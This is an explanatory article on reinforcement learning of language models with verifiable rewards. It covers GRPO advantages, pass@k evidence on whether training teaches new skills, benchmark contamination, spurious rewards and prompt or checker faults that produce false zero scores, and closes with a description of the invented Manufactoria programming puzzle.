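# Reinforcement learning of language models on procedurally generated tasks absent from their pretraining data

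## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and the dispute over new skills

A large language model acquires most of its abilities from text that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model writes answers to a set of problems, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Laboratories now routinely use this stage to improve models at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

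Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to settling whether reinforcement learning teaches models new skills, because pretraining text is full of school algebra, competition problems and code, and nobody can say exactly which methods a model has learned from it. Several groups have therefore invented tasks, such as puzzles with made-up rules or small artificial programming languages. A computer program can generate any number of these tasks, the model cannot have seen them in pretraining, and it may fail every one before reinforcement learning. If it solves them afterward, there are fewer possible sources for the skill.

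### Pretraining, rollouts and rewards

Training begins with pretraining, in which a neural network processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible next token after a prompt, and it writes text by sampling one token after another. It tends to continue the user's text instead of replying to it, so developers usually add instruction tuning, a shorter round of training on requests paired with good responses.

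Reinforcement learning starts from one of these checkpoints, the starting model. Papers often call it the "base model" even when it has been trained further after pretraining, which can mislead. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used purely pretrained starting models for mathematics. They used instruction-tuned ones for programming and for problems with images, because reinforcement learning straight from a pretrained model is unstable on those tasks.

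During training, the model samples several complete answers, or rollouts, to each prompt, and each rollout receives a reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward, for example by comparing a final number with the known result or running code against tests. Most set-ups use a binary reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A dense reward gives partial credit, such as the share of tests the code passes. With either kind of reward, the model sees a correct solution only if it writes one itself, and most of the dispute over new skills stems from this.

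A procedural generator is a program that builds tasks from a template and random numbers. One for graph colouring might draw ten points, link some pairs at random, make sure a solution exists, and print a request to give each point one of three colours so that no two linked points match. A short program can then check an answer one link at a time, so nobody has to write out a solution. Changing the random seed gives a different puzzle, and using twenty points instead of ten gives a harder one.

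### GRPO, one group at a time

The usual training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced as a variant of the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network to estimate how well the model should be doing on a prompt. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt.

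For one prompt, the model samples a group of G answers, commonly 8 or 16, and the checker gives each a reward R of 1 or 0. Suppose n of them are right. The mean reward is n/G, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, works out as √(n(G−n))/G. Each answer then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

advantage = (R − n/G) ÷ (√(n(G−n))/G)

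For a right answer, the numerator is (G−n)/G and the expression simplifies to √((G−n)/n). For a wrong answer, it simplifies to −√(n/(G−n)). Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, give the same two values in terms of the success rate n/G. The optimizer then changes the parameters to make each answer more or less probable in proportion to its advantage. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so a clumsy step in a right answer is reinforced as strongly as the step that solved the problem.

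If one answer in a group of sixteen is right (G = 16, n = 1), the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about +3.87, and each of the fifteen wrong answers gets −0.0625/0.242, or about −0.26. The advantages sum to zero, with one large positive value and fifteen small negative ones. If eight of the sixteen answers were right, each right answer would get +1 and each wrong answer −1.

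The figure of 3.87 overstates how much the model learns from a lone success. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the update from one prompt equals the group's standard deviation times a contrast, which is the average direction that favours the right answers minus the average direction that favours the wrong ones. The standard deviation is 0.242 for one success in sixteen and 0.5 for eight, so for a contrast of the same size the prompt with one success moves the model about half as far. Under Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation, it would move the model less than a quarter as far, so the division favours hard prompts. The update from a lone success is also noisy, because the average for the right answers then rests on a single text, including its accidental features. *Learning Robust Reasoning through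 Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) derives that the variance of this average shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of right answers.

With n = 0 there is no update, because every reward is 0 and so is every difference from the mean. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, and every advantage comes out as 0. Dropping the division does not help, since the numerators are still 0. A near miss and gibberish get the same score, so the algorithm cannot prefer one to the other. A group in which all sixteen answers are right also produces no update, but the model has little left to learn from that problem. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of problems that a group almost never solves the "dead zone". The system in *DAPO* (2025) discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts to replace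 them.

How often this happens depends on p, the probability that a single answer is right. A group of sixteen contains at least one success with probability 1−(1−p)^16, which is 56% when p is 5%, 1.6% when p is one in a thousand, and about 16 in a million when p is one in a million. A trainer can keep sampling the same prompt until a success turns up, but this takes many samples when p is small. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of samples needed for at least one success and one failure as 1/(p(1−p)) − 1, which is 3 when p is 50%, about a thousand when p is one in a thousand, and about a million when p is one in a million.

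A task that the starting model never solves therefore gives plain GRPO with a binary reward no signal to learn from. In experiments on invented tasks, however, an update from an easy puzzle may raise the success rate on a hard one that has so far contributed nothing, because all prompts share one set of parameters. Experimenters can also supply the missing signal, for example with a dense reward, with easier instances early in training, or by giving the model the opening part of a correct solution. A run that succeeds with such help is still evidence about what reinforcement learning can build, but any account of how it succeeded has to include the help.

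### Measuring what a model can do at all

Average accuracy can rise because a model has learned a new skill or because it has become more reliable at an old one, so researchers use pass@k to distinguish the two. They sample k answers to each problem and count the problem as solved if at least one answer passes the checker. Pass@k is the share of problems solved. For one problem with success probability p, the expected value is 1−(1−p)^k. In practice, evaluators draw more than k samples per problem and calculate the chance that a random subset of k contains a passing answer, which gives a steadier estimate than drawing exactly k.

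Pass@k can help distinguish sharpening from discovery. Suppose a trained model solves a certain puzzle 60% of the time. If the starting model solved it 2% of the time, its pass@1 was 2%, but its pass@256 was already over 99%, so the two models differ greatly at one attempt and very little at 256. Training made a solution that the starting model could already produce more common, which is sharpening. If the starting model's success rate was instead one in ten million, its pass@256 was about 0.003%, and a large gap between the models remains at any practical number of samples. Discovery here means producing solutions that the starting model did not produce within any practical number of samples. The difference between sharpening and discovery is therefore one of degree and depends on the sampling budget.

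### The sceptical case

Yue and colleagues applied this test to a range of published models and to some they trained themselves. The mathematics models came from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 families, had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and were trained with GRPO or a similar algorithm. At k = 1 the trained models were clearly better. On every mathematics benchmark, the starting models caught up and then passed them as k rose into the tens and hundreds, and the results on code and visual problems were similar. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128.

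In one of their own runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition problems and tested it on 821 held-out problems from the same collection. After 450 steps, pass@1 had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with thirty problems, a starting model solved 23 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved.

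Mathematics answers are short, so a model that guesses often enough will get some right. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read by hand the solutions to the hardest questions in a set of school problems, those with an average accuracy below 5%. The starting model had answered 25 of these questions correctly, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. The pattern also held for code, which is harder to guess because a program must pass all its tests. The evidence is weaker for their further claim that the trained models' reasoning already lies within the starting model's range. That evidence comes partly from perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a given model, for answers to only two AIME problems.

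They explain the pattern by comparing language models with game-playing systems, which began with random play and found their own strategies in Go and Atari games. There are vastly more possible texts than moves in a game, so a model that wrote at random would never receive a reward. Pretraining gives the model habits that make rewards possible, but those habits also keep its sampled answers close to what it would have written without reinforcement learning.

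In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models question by question, which catches changes that an average hides. For each question, they recorded whether the starting model, the trained model, both or neither produced a verified answer within a fixed number of samples, up to 16,384 on some tasks. They mainly studied ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had undergone unusually long reinforcement learning. Four of the eight authors had also worked on ProRL. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model had missed, but missed 175 that the starting model had solved. In every model comparison, the trained model lost more questions than it gained.

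The first version of ProRL reports results on individual puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a public collection of procedural generators. These results vary more than the totals.

| Puzzle | Starting model, k = 1 | Trained model, k = 1 | Largest k | Starting model, largest k | Trained model, largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard | 12.0% | 96.0% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Dice | 0.0% | 18.0% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
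| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0.0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Boxnet | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Leg counting | 4.0% | 28.0% | 1,024 | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Hard graph colouring is a clear case of sharpening. On leg counting, the trained model solved more problems than the starting model in one attempt, but a narrower range of problems given many attempts. The results on dice and the 20-point graphs are useful to anyone who wants to train on tasks where the model scores zero. The starting model solved none of these problems in one attempt, but given thousands of attempts it solved all of the dice problems and nine in ten of the graphs. Boxnet is the best candidate for discovery in the table because the trained model still led by fifteen points at 16,384 samples, though the starting model's score was still rising.

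Both groups also found that training on outside solutions does widen a model's range. Yue and colleagues used distillation, in which a smaller model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one, and the distilled model beat its starting point at every k. Wu and colleagues compared supervised training on solutions with reinforcement learning, using the same starting model and dataset for both. The supervised version kept or extended its coverage on all six benchmarks, while the reinforcement-learning version lost coverage on four. The models could therefore learn more than reinforcement learning taught them, but they lacked a source to learn it from.

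### Zero, and very small numbers

A model that learns only from its own samples also faces a limit in principle. It never samples an answer to which it gives probability zero, so it never receives a reward that would make that answer more likely. Wu and colleagues make this argument precise in an appendix. For a given question, let c be the total probability that the starting model gives to right answers. Among all distributions that reach some higher success rate ρ, the one closest to the starting model multiplies the probability of every right answer by ρ/c and scales down the probabilities of all the wrong ones. Going from 10% to 50%, for example, multiplies the probability of each right answer by five. The right answers keep their relative proportions, and any that started at zero stay at zero.

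Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, cite Wu and colleagues for a theoretical argument that RLVR cannot take a model beyond the limits of its starting point. The current version of Wu and colleagues' paper, *The Invisible Leash*, is milder, as is its subtitle, "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin", and it contains the main reply to the argument. A language model turns its raw score for each token into a probability with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total. An exponential is never zero, so every token has some positive probability at every point. So does every finite text, including the correct solution to a puzzle that nobody had thought of when the model was trained. Probabilities do become zero when a sampler discards the least likely tokens, as the evaluations by Yue and colleagues did with the bottom 5%, but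 a trainer can leave out that step.

The premise of the argument from principle thus almost never holds, and the question is how small the probability is. Suppose two puzzles have success rates of three in ten thousand and one in a trillion. Both will most likely score zero at pass@128, and even 8,192 failures in a row are consistent with a rate of up to 0.037%. The difference matters in training, however. Sun and colleagues sample 768 answers per training step, 16 for each of 48 prompts. A success would turn up about every four steps if every prompt had the first rate, but would take more than a billion steps at the second.

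A model may have a very small probability of solving a problem even if it can do every step. Suppose a solution takes twenty steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently. It then solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it solves the problem 36% of the time. Under the pass@k test, this counts as discovery for any ordinary k. A sceptic could fairly say that the model already knew every step, and an optimist could answer that executing twenty steps reliably is the new skill. I do not see how a pass@k curve could settle this disagreement.

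 The pass@k curve cannot decide between them.

The appendix result has another weakness as a ceiling on real training. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k could never fall at any k if training multiplied the probabilities of all correct answers to a question by a common factor, but it fell repeatedly in their experiments. Real updates change parameters shared by every answer to every question, so training on some answers also changes the probabilities of others. This spillover caused the measured losses, but the theorem does not rule out that it could also help by raising the probabilities of answers that training never sampled.

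The measurements are solid, but most of the benchmarks cover mathematics, code and general knowledge, where pretraining is rich and the starting models were already strong. Qwen2.5-7B solved 96% of one standard mathematics set within 256 attempts before any reinforcement learning, which left almost nothing new for training to discover. Wu and colleagues make the same point about their own scores. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and they found that using 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 slightly improved pass@k at large k but did not close the gap. Sun and colleagues instead tested an invented programming puzzle on which their starting model scored zero at pass@128. Plain GRPO with a binary reward made no progress, but a model trained with partial credit at first improved suddenly after a delay and ended up solving every test problem.

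### Four degrees of novelty

Researchers can mean quite different things when they call a task new to the model, and some kinds of newness challenge the sceptical case more than others.

The mildest kind of novelty is a new instance of a familiar puzzle, where only the random numbers change, as with a graph that nobody has drawn before. A model can't rely on memorized answers to these instances, but it can still use memorized methods. Sun and colleagues built some task families close to this by having a language model rewrite the story around a known competition problem without changing the algorithm. They do not claim that these families are outside the pretraining data.

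In tasks with new rules, the experimenter makes up what counts as a solution. For example, a graph-colouring puzzle might require every red point to have exactly two blue neighbours. The model has to work from the stated rules, though it will have seen many rules of a similar form.

Some tasks require the answer in a notation that did not exist when the model was trained. A model can then score zero even though it knows how to solve the puzzle, because it cannot write a valid answer. In that case, reinforcement learning may mostly teach the model the notation's grammar.

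A new solution method is the most demanding kind of new skill, because the procedures the model knows fail or do not apply and it has to find another. Sun and colleagues give an example in which the model must write a program that computes the position of a ball bouncing inside a moving box at a given time. They trained models on ordinary cases and tested them on special starting conditions that make the ball's path repeat exactly. Cases of this type were the hardest for the trained models.

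A task can have one of these properties without the others. A well-known puzzle in an invented language is new only in its notation, and an invented rule system may be solvable by ordinary trial and error. Sun and colleagues claim that their programming puzzle combines unfamiliar syntax, unseen problem families and unusual strategies. The claim about strategies is the hardest to check, because nobody has a list of the methods that occur in pretraining text.

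A task's novelty relative to the pretraining data is also separate from how much an experiment's test tasks differ from its training tasks. Sun and colleagues classify the second difference with three terms from Margaret Boden's work on creativity. Exploratory cases are harder versions of the same task, compositional cases combine skills that the model practised separately, and transformative cases need a different approach.

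Yue and colleagues' conclusion is about reasoning patterns, or methods. A model that learns to solve new instances of a familiar puzzle, or to write a familiar solution in an unfamiliar notation, does not contradict that conclusion, even if its score rises from zero to 100 per cent.

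## Checking that a task is new and that a zero score means a missing skill

A rise in a model's score from 0% to 90% on an invented puzzle is evidence of a new skill only if neither the puzzle nor its solutions appeared in the pretraining data and the model could not solve the puzzle before reinforcement learning. If it scored 0% because the prompt was unsuitable or the checker rejected good answers, the training may have taught it little more than the expected answer format.

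### Grounds for calling a task new

The simplest evidence that a task is new is its date. The 2025 AIME questions are newer than the training data of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, so that data cannot contain the questions or their answers. It can still contain the methods that solve them, as it can for new instances of a familiar puzzle.

Inventing a notation gives stronger evidence that a task is new. Sun and colleagues took their programming puzzle from a 2010 Flash game whose solutions survived only as images on old websites, and they rewrote its two-dimensional factories as programs in a new syntax. But they say the game's logic resembles that of finite-state automata, which are standard textbook material, so a model may already know much of the reasoning.

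Meaningless names can also make a task's vocabulary unfamiliar. An experimenter can call a function "zib" instead of "reverse", or write questions about invented facts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used invented facts in a lookup task of one or two steps. The new name gives no clue to the operation, but the model may have performed that operation many times.

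Changing a rule in a known game, such as having rooks move diagonally in chess, makes memorized openings useless but leaves most other knowledge of the game intact. It also makes failure harder to interpret, because a model that keeps moving its rooks in straight lines may be able to plan under the new rule once it stops applying the old one.

The strongest evidence that a task is new comes from searching the training corpus, which is possible for the OLMo models because their developers publish the data. A list of the corpus's sources is weaker evidence. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) infers that its training problems are uncontaminated because none of the datasets appears among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but a general web crawl can pick up copies of a dataset that isn't listed. Even a full search can show only that the puzzle is absent, not that every method for solving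 it is. Training a model from scratch on a controlled corpus reduces this uncertainty, as does deliberately removing a skill from a trained model. Later sections describe an example of each.

### Completing benchmark problems from fragments

Contamination, the presence of test problems in pretraining data, became a pressing concern after Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, assigning rewards by coin toss raised it by 21.4, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1. On AIME 2025, which the model could not have seen, the rewards that did not use correct labels changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo-2 models gained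 little from random or incorrect rewards on any benchmark, and some got worse.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that wrote *The Invisible Leash*, suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen had memorized the benchmark. They cut each problem off after 40%, 60% or 80% of its text and let the model continue, always choosing the most likely next token. They then measured how often the model reproduced the missing part word for word, and how often its continuation contained the correct answer. A model that was only reasoning should do badly on both, because an incomplete question usually has no definite answer. One problem asked how many integers n greater than 1 meet a certain condition, but was cut off before the condition was given. Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing condition, that 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and worked out the correct answer, 7. Llama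 3.1-8B made up a different question.

The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed word for word from the first 60%.

| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Minerva | LiveMathBench (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 42.2 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 33.7 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6 | 48.2 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
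| Llama 3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Qwen scores drop to zero on the two benchmarks released after the Qwen2.5 models, as expected if the older problems were in the training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 fragments but only 2.0% of those from LiveMathBench.

The completion figures are convincing because pretrained models are trained to continue text. The comparison of answers with Llama is much weaker evidence. Llama 3.1-8B answered 2.4% of the MATH-500 fragments correctly but only 1.6% of the full questions, so its low score on fragments doesn't show whether it had memorized the problems. A low completion rate also doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated. Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of the MATH-500 problems from 60% of the text and the post-trained Qwen3-8B only 5.8%, yet the post-trained model still answered 21.4% of the fragments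 correctly. Some of those answers may be guesses, since an instruction-tuned Llama model of the same size got 15.0%, but post-training can evidently hide a good deal of memorized text from the completion test.

As a control, Wu and colleagues wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, which builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained on 700 problems at a time and validated on 300. The answers are often long decimals, so a binary reward almost never paid out, and they replaced it with partial credit. If a is the model's answer and b the correct one, then, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

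reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on problems of five and ten steps, and its average reward rose above the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at five steps that faded at ten. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, quickly ruined the model.

### What random rewards can and cannot show

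Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about the answer, but they can still move a model in a consistent direction. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, the part of GRPO that stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved too far from its old value. Wu and colleagues give an example with a limit of 20% either way. A token with probability 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before clipping stopped its rise, which is impossible, but clipping does stop its fall at 0.68. Likely tokens therefore gain probability over many coin tosses. A token at 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so it has no such bias. In Qwen, the answers to MATH-500 already consisted mostly of likely tokens, while those to ten-step arithmetic often did not.

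On this account, random rewards bring out whatever a model was already inclined to write, but researchers disagree about whether that is a recalled answer or a way of reasoning. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning in Python code that it cannot run. On MATH-500, its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without, and the share of answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90% during training on spurious rewards.

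Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) favour memorized answers as the explanation for gains from spurious rewards in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. They repeated the fragment test and found the same memorization in Qwen3-8B but none in Llama 3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on spurious rewards lowered the perplexity of MATH-500 answers while raising that of the full text, and they could strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling the activity of particular neurons. Their evidence is weaker than it appears, because they label a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of the conclusion. They also chose Minerva as one of their two main sets for studying contamination because its scores had changed so much. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of the 272 Minerva problems from 60% of the text in the test by Wu and colleagues,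 so memorized answers are unlikely to explain a large gain there.

Contamination cannot explain the gains that Mao and colleagues measured on freshly generated arithmetic problems. One OLMo-2 checkpoint, saved early in a late stage of training on curated data, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points across eight runs with random rewards. Four of those runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. But across twelve checkpoints from the same stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three checkpoints gained more than ten points. Mao and colleagues conclude that training can make a dormant ability usable, and they allow that the change may be as shallow as a better decoding strategy.

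The evidence for memorization in Qwen is strong on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024, but a score can also rise without instruction for other reasons. Reward can rise without the model learning the task. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained entirely on wrong labels, which were answers it already tended to give, earned 149% more reward on average than one trained on clean data, but its accuracy got worse.

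### How a capable model scores zero

For the same checkpoints, a near-zero score was a poor guide to how much training would help. At the end of ordinary pretraining, OLMo-2 solved 2.5% of the arithmetic problems, and 500 steps of training with correct rewards added 79.5 points on average. A much earlier checkpoint gained 0.4 points from the same training. In another comparison, two checkpoints both started at 3.5%, but their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

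The largest measured false zero comes from the prompt template, the fixed wording around each question. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math models the same problems in four ways. One used the R1 template, which describes a conversation between a user and an assistant and asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. The scores are percentages of problems solved with one answer per problem.

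| Prompt | 1.5B model, MATH-500 | 7B model, MATH-500 | 7B model, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's own template | 33.0 | 50.6 | 38.6 |
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 61.6 | 22.5 |
| The question alone | 61.8 | 69.0 | 45.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model solved none of the 500 problems with the R1 template and more than two-thirds of them with no template. A researcher who began reinforcement learning from the R1 template could have reported a rise from zero on a task that the model already did well. When Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the smaller model on a suitable set of questions, it averaged about 40% over five benchmarks from any of three starting prompts. They conclude that the template destroyed an ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilt.

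In tests by Wu and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B solved only 1.6% of MATH-500 while its instruction-tuned version solved 43.6%, probably because pretrained models tend to continue a prompt instead of answering it. Liu and colleagues found that Llama models, unlike Qwen2.5, answer questions more often with a template than without one. Even wording unrelated to the task can matter. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post accompanying the paper by Shao and colleagues, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt.

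A model can also score zero on a problem it solved because its answer is in the wrong format. Math checkers often look for the answer inside a LaTeX box and give no credit for a correct answer outside it. When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for producing any non-empty box, right or wrong, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points. A checker can also require needless precision. The answer to one RandomCalculation problem is 8586.00036544592. An exact comparison would score 8586 as 0, while the partial-credit formula scores it 0.9998. Other faulty checkers reject 1/2 when the stored answer is 0.5, or accept only one of several valid solutions to a puzzle.

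Tokenization can obscure a puzzle's layout. Models read tokens, not characters, so a row of eight identical symbols in a grid may become a single token, while the row below it, with one different symbol, becomes three. Cells that line up on a person's screen then have no consistent position in the model's input. An experimenter can put spaces between the cells, and can ask the model to copy the grid or name the symbol at a given row and column before attributing a failure to poor reasoning.

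A model can score zero because a short output limit cuts it off before it states an answer. On some tasks, this happens however skilled the model is. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with twelve disks takes 4,095 moves, so no model can list them all within 4,096 tokens if each move takes several tokens. In the symbol-rewriting experiments described later, an output limit defines difficulty.

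When instructions are unclear, a model can fail despite reading the rules sensibly. If a puzzle asks for a sum that uses the given numbers but the checker requires every number exactly once, a model that leaves one out fails because of a rule the prompt didn't state. A person who tries a few puzzles from the prompt alone will usually find such gaps. Mao and colleagues showed that the instruction itself can have a large effect. They gave random rewards and replaced every training question with random tokens, so the model saw no arithmetic problems during this training. With the mathematics instruction still in place, an OLMo-2 checkpoint rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

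### Checks on a zero score

An experimenter can test for most of these faults before any training, starting with the checks that cost least.

1. Read some of the failed answers and count how many stop at the output limit. Rerun the unfinished ones with a longer limit.
2. Score the saved answers again with a lenient parser, the parser being the part of the checker that finds the answer in the text. It should look for the answer anywhere and accept equivalent forms. A higher score means that the first parser was discarding correct work. The lenient parser is unsafe as a training reward because it also accepts accidents. In the fragment test, Llama 3.1-8B got credit for one AIME 2025 problem that it had "solved" from 40% of the text by faulty reasoning.
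3. Try a trivial instance in exactly the same format, such as a graph of two points. If the model fails that too, its failure on twenty points shows nothing about planning. Several small sizes are better than one. Without a template, the Qwen2.5 models did best on RandomCalculation problems of three steps and worse on those of one or two.
4. Put worked examples in the prompt, taken from easy instances so that they show the form of an answer without giving away a method for hard ones. Run the test without examples as well, because examples can do harm. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model solved none of the thirty problems after four worked examples and five when it saw only the question.
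5. Compute a partial-credit score and compare it with what a poor answer would earn. Under the formula for RandomCalculation, a guess of 6,500 for a problem whose answer is about 6,490.42 earns almost exactly half marks, so an average of 0.5 could consist entirely of wrong answers.

When the expected score from random guessing is known, comparing the model's score with it is another check. On the invented-facts questions of Mao and colleagues, a model that knew nothing should score about 25%. A score well below chance, like the one in the later section on chess in general-purpose models, suggests that something is systematically causing the model to avoid correct answers.

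Training runs with random or format-only rewards make a useful control. Mao and colleagues prove that a reward drawn independently of the answer carries no information about correctness, so any gain from it did not come from learning which answers were right. The control needs many runs and a comparison of averages, since the best of 32 random-reward runs can look impressive by luck.

### What zero successes rule out

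If the checks find no fault and the model still fails all 128 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. A model with success rate p fails 128 independent attempts with probability (1−p)^128, which drops below 5% once p exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/128), or about 2.3%. For large numbers of attempts, the limit is close to three divided by the number of attempts. A rate of 2.3% is still enough for training, since it would supply about 18 correct answers per step with the 768 rollouts that Sun and colleagues use.

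The attempts must be random samples. A model that always picks the most likely token writes the same text every time, so 128 such attempts count as one. The limit also applies only to the prompt, output length and checker in use. Thousands of failures with the R1 template would not have shown how Qwen2.5-Math-7B does on a question given without a template.

A hundred problems with 128 attempts each give 12,800 failures, and the limit falls to about 0.023%, or one success in about 4,300 attempts. That limit holds for each problem if they are all equally hard, but otherwise only for their average. Suppose the model solves one of the hundred problems 2% of the time and the rest never. Its average success rate is then 0.02%, and it will fail all 128 attempts at the one solvable problem about 7.5% of the time. During training, the model would get at least one correct answer to that problem in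 more than a quarter of its groups of sixteen attempts, which is enough for GRPO to start learning.

The hundred problems are also only a sample of the generator's output. If one puzzle in fifty is an easy case that the model always solves, a test set of a hundred has a 13% chance of containing none of them, while a training set of 5,000 will contain about a hundred. Sampling a few answers to each of several thousand problems would reveal these easy cases, but sampling more answers to the same hundred test problems would not.

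## Manufactoria: an invented programming puzzle learned from zero

Sun and colleagues took a model from zero at pass@128 to a perfect score on Manufactoria, an invented programming puzzle named after the Flash game that inspired it. The puzzles are part of *DELTA*, a benchmark of generated programming problems that the group presented at NeurIPS 2025. How strongly the result challenges the sceptical case depends on what the model lacked at the start.

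### Robots, tapes and factories

In Manufactoria, a robot enters a factory carrying a row of coloured tapes, and the factory has to send it to the right destination. The language model writes the factory as a text program made of connected nodes. A puller node removes the tape at the front of the row and picks the next node according to the tape's colour. One type of puller handles red and blue, the other yellow and green. If the front tape is another colour, or no tape is left, the puller removes nothing and follows its EMPTY branch. A painter node adds a tape of one colour to the back of the row.

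A robot is accepted if it reaches the END node and its remaining tapes meet any condition the puzzle sets. It is rejected if it goes to NONE or circulates forever. Any branch the program leaves out leads to NONE.

The factory below solves a small puzzle of this kind. It accepts a robot if the robot's tape of reds and blues has a blue immediately followed by a red.

```
START start:
    NEXT s0

PULLER_RB s0:
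    [R] s0
    [B] s1

PULLER_RB s1:
    [R] end
    [B] s1

END end
```

A robot carrying red, blue, blue, red (RBBR) passes through it as follows.

| Step | Node | Tape on arrival | Colour removed | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s0 | RBBR | R | s0 |
| 2 | s0 | BBR | B | s1 |
| 3 | s1 | BR | B | s1 |
| 4 | s1 | R | R | end |

A robot is at s1 whenever the last tape removed was blue. In step 3 the factory needs a red but reads a second blue. It does not reject the robot, because the new blue may begin the pattern. A robot carrying RRB ends at s1 with no tape left, and since s1 has no EMPTY branch, it goes to NONE. A robot with a yellow tape ahead of the pattern also goes to NONE, which is a mistake if yellow is allowed, so a factory for all four colours needs yellow-green pullers as well.

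Sun and colleagues wrote generators for 14 families of puzzles and sorted them into four tiers by the average score of four widely used models. These eight families show the range.

| Family | Tier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| START | Basic | Accept if the tape starts with BR |
| EXACT | Basic | Accept if the tape is exactly RBB |
| APPEND | Basic | Add RBR to the end of the tape |
| HAS | Easy | Accept if the tape contains RYY |
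| REGEX | Easy | Accept if the tape is RBR, once or more, then at most one B |
| COMPR | Easy | Read blue as 1 and red as 0; accept if the number is at least 13 |
| PREPEND | Medium | Put BR at the beginning of the tape |
| ADD | Hard | Read the tape as a binary number and add 8 |

On the Medium families, only OpenAI's GPT-5 had more than trivial success, and no model solved the Hard ones. Nobody seems to have published Manufactoria scores for models released after GPT-5, so these results only show what models could do as of September 2025.

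### How new the puzzles are

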